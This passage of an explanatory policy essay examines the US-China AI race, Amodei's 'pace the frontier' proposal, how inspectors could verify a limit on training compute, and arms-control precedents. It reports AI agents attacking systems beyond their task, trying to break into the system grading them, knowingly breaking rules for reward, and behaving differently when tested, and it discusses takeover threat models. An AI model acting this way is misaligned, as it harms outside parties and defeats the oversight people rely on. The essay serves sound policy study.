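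The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that is a bad trade-off. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its own practices are far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Setting an example is therefore a weak reason to race, particularly if the practice others most need to copy is slowing down.

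### Whether faster progress would reduce uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in 2025, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, that accelerating AGI development could stabilize relations between states by resolving uncertainty. This is plausible because governments that don't know what AGI can do may prepare for the worst. If AGI turned out to be less decisive than they feared, they would have less reason to race or attack, and learning this sooner would shorten the dangerous period of uncertainty.

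The state that builds an AI system learns what it can do first, and its rival may find out much later. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. Racing also encourages secrecy, even though publishing results reduces uncertainty more reliably than getting them faster. Foreign governments learned in April 2026 what Claude Mythos Preview could do because Anthropic told the public. A company determined to hide its progress would have left them uncertain.

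### How a race uses up time

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing harms the racer even if AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. They learn less about how to control each generation, so they are less prepared for the next.

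They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show what else is lost by racing. In the model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI is below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can show that its next model will cross that level, but they are of little benefit if the developer can't then hold back. More time doesn't solve every problem with testing, since Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

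Supporters of racing answer that safety research depends on better AI, which gives researchers more relevant systems to study and may eventually do the research for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the best arguments against their view, and Amodei largely agrees with it. He thinks pausing in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are useful enough to study that extra time is now worth having. The argument is therefore a stronger case against pausing in 2023 than for hurrying now. AI that can do research would increase the amount of safety work done each month, but a company in a close race would be tempted to use it to build the next model instead.

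Better alignment would also leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways catastrophe could happen: AI takeover, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. As an illustration, if each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent, and eliminating AI takeover would lower it only to about 19 percent. In practice the dangers aren't fully independent. For example, AI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

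Protection against the remaining four dangers depends heavily on laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up at will. Secrecy slows them further, because legislators and voters cannot discuss systems they don't know about. A race could also make war more likely in ways unrelated to preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues fear it would hasten the automation of nuclear decisions, which might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

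Finally, a state may take all these risks and still lose the race. At most one country can win, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner may be the country most willing to ignore safety. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably far too small to reach AGI, but the danger grows as the necessary computing power gets cheaper.

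### Small and large leads

A lead of a few months gives a state little power over its rival and little time to spend on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through many levels. A state with level 30 AI might dominate a rival with level 15 AI, even if a one-level lead never gave any state an advantage. The winner of a race might need to be several generations ahead to dominate its rival, though supporters of racing often write as if reaching AGI first were enough.

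A lead in AI is hard to keep while others can copy or steal the technology. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies' security was generally at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state spies. A leader with poor security could therefore accept the extra risk of rushing ahead and then lose its lead to theft.

A lead of several years would give a careful government time to test its systems thoroughly, but its rival would fear that lead more than a shorter one, and a domestic dictator would find it more useful. Such a lead could reduce the risk of losing control if it came from slower rivals or much better security. If it came from rushing through an intelligence explosion, the leader would have faced most of the danger before it gained any time for testing. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires a government to gain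 a lead large enough to allow for testing, without rushing much to get it, and to be willing to give up part of that lead.

### AI agents that attacked outside systems

Events in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) draws on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being told to, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

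Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in those four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

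A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation is less alarming than one that knows it is breaking the rules. Rendall and colleagues think both problems may exist. They cite the investigations of the OpenAI case and a report from the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules to get reward. No one had told the agents to harm outsiders in either case, and both cases show that a model can treat success in a test as more important than the test's limits.

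These incidents show that several leading developers could not reliably contain the models they had already built. They don't prove that racing makes AI dangerous, because a company without competitors could also set up a test badly. But competition gives companies a reason to spend less time checking test environments and studying why models misbehave. The incidents also support the argument that researchers need capable models to study, since weaker ones could not have carried out such attacks. This argument is a reason to study today's models thoroughly before building stronger ones.

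### Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow how fast it makes AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but his company had privileged information about what unreleased models could do.

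Amodei did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
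3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

His main competitors responded quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk called Amodei "right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspects that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier. He also notes that Anthropic's own staff had warned of the danger days earlier. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone,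 and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, had put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent.

Trump rejected a slowdown, and so did Beijing, although slower American progress would have helped Chinese companies catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that China dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made that response easier by warning, in the same essay that appealed for joint restraint, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Such an appeal is unlikely to persuade a government that it also describes as the main threat.

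Supporters of racing call the plan self-defeating. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would hurt American open-weight models as well as the search for superintelligence, because a company cannot recall a model that anyone can download. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. This is a fair objection to any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw their models, but it applies much less to outside evaluation, because evaluators could inspect an open model before its release as easily as a closed one.

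Other critics thought the proposal too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they work beside much better-paid employees whose jobs they might want. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily could still find problems and tell the public, but they could not stop a company that chose to continue.

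### Whether any leader has spent its lead on safety

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Amodei credits the accord with encouraging steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Agreeing to audits also doesn't, by itself, reduce anyone's lead.

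Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice of speed for safety so far. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to protect its model files from theft and improve its alignment work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

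Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, considers two weeks almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from an AI it could no longer stop, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six of the proposed legal waits would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the range of extra time Amodei wants. Both figures are upper limits, because a company could continue its research during each wait using people and older models.

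Häggström thinks Anthropic should act even if its competitors don't. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Anthropic stopped alone, its American competitors would probably take the lead long before any Chinese company did. A company that fears losing its place to another American company can therefore have a strong reason to hurry even when the United States has time to wait. The second step of Amodei's plan would deal with that problem, but a company can't take that step alone.

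Most other conduct since September looks more like competition than restraint. Google released four Gemini models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Frequent releases give little sign of a slowdown, though they don't prove that a company is neglecting safety.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

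Holding a model back from customers does little to prevent loss of control, because the developer's staff may still be using it to build the next one. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. By early December, Anthropic had given up a small part of its own lead for safety, but neither the United States nor China had announced that it would give up any of its national lead.

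### What safety rules would cost

American opponents of regulation often say that safety rules would make America lose the AI race to China. In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much such rules would affect the race in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He started from America's ten-to-one advantage in computing power, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. The rules he considered, such as California's SB 53, included tests of whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

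He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million per company, based on the budgets of two non-profit groups that already did similar work. Training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for outside audits and technology to track where chips are. Together, these costs would reduce a ten-to-one advantage to about 9.8 to one.

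The table converts such changes into time, assuming that a tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years and that every doubling is worth the same amount of time. Each doubling is therefore worth about four to seven months.

| Change | American advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2 percent to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 20 percent | 8.3 to 1 | 1 to 2 months |
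| Safety rules double training costs | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chip sales cut the advantage to two to one | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the possible effect of large sales of advanced chips to China. Alexander found it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting such sales. Some of his figures now look too generous to the United States. In Segal's data, the United States had about five times China's computing power in May 2025, and its lead in models is closer to four to nine months than to one or two years. Even with those figures, a 2 percent cost would take only a few days off the lead.

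Alexander's 1 percent figure is a rough guess based on conversations, and he sympathises with the people proposing the rules. His method also measures expense better than delay. A rule that made a developer wait for a licence could be cheap to follow but still delay its work by months. His estimate also doesn't cover Leavy's case, in which a rule might make some open models impossible to release. His conclusion is sound for disclosure, testing and reporting, but it doesn't show that every safety measure imposes almost no burden.

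Some rules could even strengthen the American position. Better security at data centres makes it harder for an AI to escape and for Chinese spies to steal it. Chip tracking could help stop smuggling. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead frightened politicians to impose much harsher ones.

A real slowdown would reduce the American lead over China far more. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 15 to 35 percent of the current lead, but the lead would shrink by that much only if every leading American company waited as long. If each new American model were delayed by a full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would lose its lead after two to five models. The actual loss would be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would then have less to copy.

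Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing the United States' lead. That is true of a short delay, but an extra year or two is longer than the whole lead. The United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China also slowed down, voluntarily or for lack of chips. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a one-year delay could also mean that some patients die before the cures arrive.

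### Racing to build and racing to deploy

Alexander's estimate covers only the race to build the best models. If China is mainly trying to put AI to use, as he believes, making the best American model slightly better would do little to counter its strategy. Rules on ordinary uses of AI might harm the American position more than safety tests at a few large developers would. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that required schools, hospitals and businesses using AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year.

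Racing to build AI and racing to deploy it also carry different risks. A race to build brings forward the first systems that people may be unable to control. Using well-understood AI in more offices and factories mostly doesn't do this, but hasty deployment in weapons, power grids or nuclear command could cause a disaster even with AI far short of superintelligence. Rapid deployment could also contribute to the gradual transfer of power that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, as institutions come to depend on AI and no longer know how to work without it.

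A country could therefore slow the development of its most advanced models while spreading safer ones quickly through its economy. It would keep much of the economic benefit and be less exposed to China's advantage in deployment. But revenue from customers pays for larger training runs, and in Sytsma's model wider use also helps the leader improve its technology. Unless governments limited how fast companies could develop the most advanced models, successful deployment would let those companies race harder.

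## Whether states that distrust each other could limit the race

Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on something that benefits both. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and disabled banks and hospitals around the world, the United States would suffer too, so each country gains when the other keeps its AI under control. But their interests conflict over coercion, because each loses when the other gains power to impose its will on it. An agreement about accidents is therefore easier to reach than one about who may hold a decisive lead.

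Many measures affect both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a leading state could coerce others. A limit on training, for example, gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI and also stops the leading state from pulling further ahead.

### Agreements that need little trust and agreements that need a lot

How much trust an agreement needs depends on how much a state would lose if its rival secretly broke it and how soon the state would find out. The table starts with the agreement that needs the least trust.

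| Agreement | What a state loses if its rival cheats | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Time to respond to an accident | It sees the damage |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Protection against a machine's mistake | It probably couldn't |
| Human control of other military decisions | Speed in battle | Mostly by fighting |
| Shared safety research | Some knowledge, with little in return | It compares what each side contributes |
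| Limits on training | Possibly its lead or its independence | It counts chips and inspects data centres |
| Joint development | Its best models and methods | Its own staff notice, perhaps too late |

If AI agents escaped from an American test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese power company, China's government would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack. A prompt American warning could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But a state could abuse an AI warning channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, and the channel wouldn't work if the other state didn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese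 balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

States need little trust in each other to agree to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, even though nobody can check that they comply. A government that let a machine start a nuclear war would endanger itself whatever its rival did, so it has its own reason to keep the promise. That incentive is weaker for conventional weapons, because a drone force that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't.

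States can share some safety research without giving away much. In December 1962, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton publicly described American precautions against accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. For AI, governments could exchange methods for containing agents or detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities. They would be less willing to share tests of a model's weapons skills, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a pathogen is partly a guide to building one.

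Limits on training need much more trust. Two states can both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, but each must be confident that the other is pausing. Joint development would need the most trust, because each side's engineers would learn the other's best methods, and the governments would have to agree in advance on who gave the finished AI its instructions. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance, so a joint laboratory for superintelligence seems very unlikely.

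### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided no way to check compliance. It also did not cover AI that interprets warnings of an attack or recommends targets, although such a system could mislead the person who makes the decision.

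American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Trump administration's first dialogue with China on the subject came in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place during trade talks in New York. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Bessent said the two sides wanted a hotline and a shared understanding of dangers such as runaway agents, the newspaper Sing Tao (2026) reported.

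Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matched the American one on the dialogue and the channel but kept the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

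On 10 November, Bessent said he expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's official account (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but the account includes no mention of a separate session on AI. In an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November,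 Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from it.

The most concrete news from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and then let drones choose every target. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how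 the agreement would work.

All of these agreements belong in the upper half of the table, among those that need the least trust. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that warnings help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Exchanging testing methods would help with that, but it would not require any company to run the tests or hold back a model that failed them.

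The dialogue is also easy to interrupt. Economic officials lead it, and Trump and Xi had yet to settle the future of their tariff truce, which AsiaOne expected them to discuss at a mid-December summit in Miami. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so a dispute unrelated to AI could end the AI talks too.

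### Why Trump refused to go further

As Xi's September visit ended, Trump explained why he was refusing deeper cooperation on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. He added that he and Xi had not spent much time discussing AI.

This is a good argument against joint development but a weaker one against other agreements. Telling China how to contain an escaped agent would reduce the United States' lead only slightly and could protect American networks from an agent that escaped in China. A limit on training wouldn't require the United States to hand over its models, although inspectors might learn something about how it builds them.

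Beijing has its own version of Trump's reasoning. If the leader refuses limits because it is ahead, and the follower refuses them because they would keep it behind, the two will not agree while the gap lasts. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, once their arsenals were roughly equal. A narrower gap in AI might likewise make an agreement easier, though close races are often more dangerous without one.

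### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might verify such a rule in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Adapted to this limit, his method would work roughly as follows:

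1. Each country declares its large data centres and the serial number of every advanced AI chip in them.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with the chip factories' production and sales records. They also visit the data centres and check a random selection of chips.
3. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the model changed, but it doesn't reveal the model.
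4. Developers keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model at various stages.
5. Inspectors choose a few fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same model, and then add up the operations in the whole run.

The limit is high enough that cheating would be easy to notice. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore occupy about 320,000 of these chips for three months and draw roughly 450 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites.

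Random checks would also catch a large violation among declared chips. If a country declared a million H100s and used 320,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 12 chips at random would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the country used only 10,000 chips, the violation would be harder to detect, but the run would take about eight years.

### What a state could hide

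Undeclared chips are the biggest weakness. A state would need about 79,000 H100s to complete the forbidden run in a year. If it owned a million, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out such a run. The state could also spread the hidden chips across ten sites, each using about 11 megawatts, which would be much harder to spot than one large data centre. Inspectors would therefore need access to chip factories, including Chinese ones that now operate outside American view.

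A developer could also disguise what declared chips were doing. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems and is then adjusted according to the results. The attempts look much like ordinary customer use, so a developer might report training as serving customers. It could also split one run into several smaller ones, each below the limit, unless the rules counted all the computing that went into a model and its predecessors. Even perfect enforcement would leave other dangers, because a developer can make a permitted model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or by running hundreds of copies together.

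### What inspectors could learn

Honest states have reasons to resist inspection too. A list of data centres, with their power supplies and cooling systems, would give a rival targets for sabotage. The number of chips would reveal how close the race was, and knowing that can make a state more reckless. The training records would contain the methods and data that companies work hardest to protect. Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors, but exempting them from the limit would leave out the users that a rival fears most.

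Inspectors could learn less if they ran their calculations on a computer inside the developer's building. Both governments would examine this computer beforehand, and it would report only whether the training run had obeyed the limit. The training data and the model would never leave the site.

Each side would still have to trust the equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden features that could track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied it, but a treaty that required monitoring software on American-designed chips would revive the same suspicion. As China switches to its own chips, the United States would have to trust monitoring software on Chinese-designed hardware. Engineers from both countries would probably need years to develop and test a system that each side accepted, so governments that might want a limit would have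 to start that work long before they agreed on one.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table shows what would happen to the 10²⁷ limit if that continued. The last column gives the number of H100s that a cheat would need to reach the same ability in a year.

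| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 79,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 9,900 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

After six years, a secret project could fit in a small building. If AI made this research four times faster, the same change would take 18 months. Better chips would reduce the numbers further. However, the estimate comes from years when researchers could run ever larger experiments, and progress might slow if a treaty prevented that.

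States that obeyed the rule would benefit from better algorithms too, so their models would keep improving at the permitted size. A limit on computing power therefore slows AI progress but doesn't stop it at a chosen level. Governments could lower the limit regularly, but they would have to negotiate each reduction or agree on an automatic schedule, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

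In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty with a much stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations and restrictions on research into more efficient training. The lower limit would leave more margin for improvements in algorithms. But about 80 H100s could exceed it within a year, so inspectors would have to account for almost every advanced chip in the world. Governments would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to monitor than chips and which many researchers would defend as free inquiry.

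### A missile treaty that worked and a nuclear plan that failed

The strongest precedent for intrusive inspection between rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and could X-ray certain departing containers to check that the missile inside was permitted, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

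Banning the whole class of missiles made the treaty easier to check, because a single missile of that type proved a violation. Under a limit on AI training, finding chips would not prove a violation, because they would still be allowed for other work. The two governments also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons after giving up these missiles. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide who dominates the world would be giving up much more by limiting its training. The treaty eventually failed when the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons. An agreement between only the United States and China would likewise leave a third country unrestricted if it got close to the frontier.

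The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed when the gap between the two sides was much wider. An international authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament before these controls, not after, with states banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners inspect its territory and to give up its own bomb project while the Americans still knew how to build one.

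AI today looks more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than in 1987. One country is ahead, the technology is changing fast, and both governments think it could affect the balance of power. Joint development is closest to the Baruch Plan, and an immediate freeze would also require China to accept second place. A limit set somewhat above both countries' current models would partly avoid that problem, because neither side would have to give up anything it already had, and both could open their data centres to inspectors on the same day. But the United States would still have more chips to run the permitted models, so China would probably want something in return, such as looser export controls.
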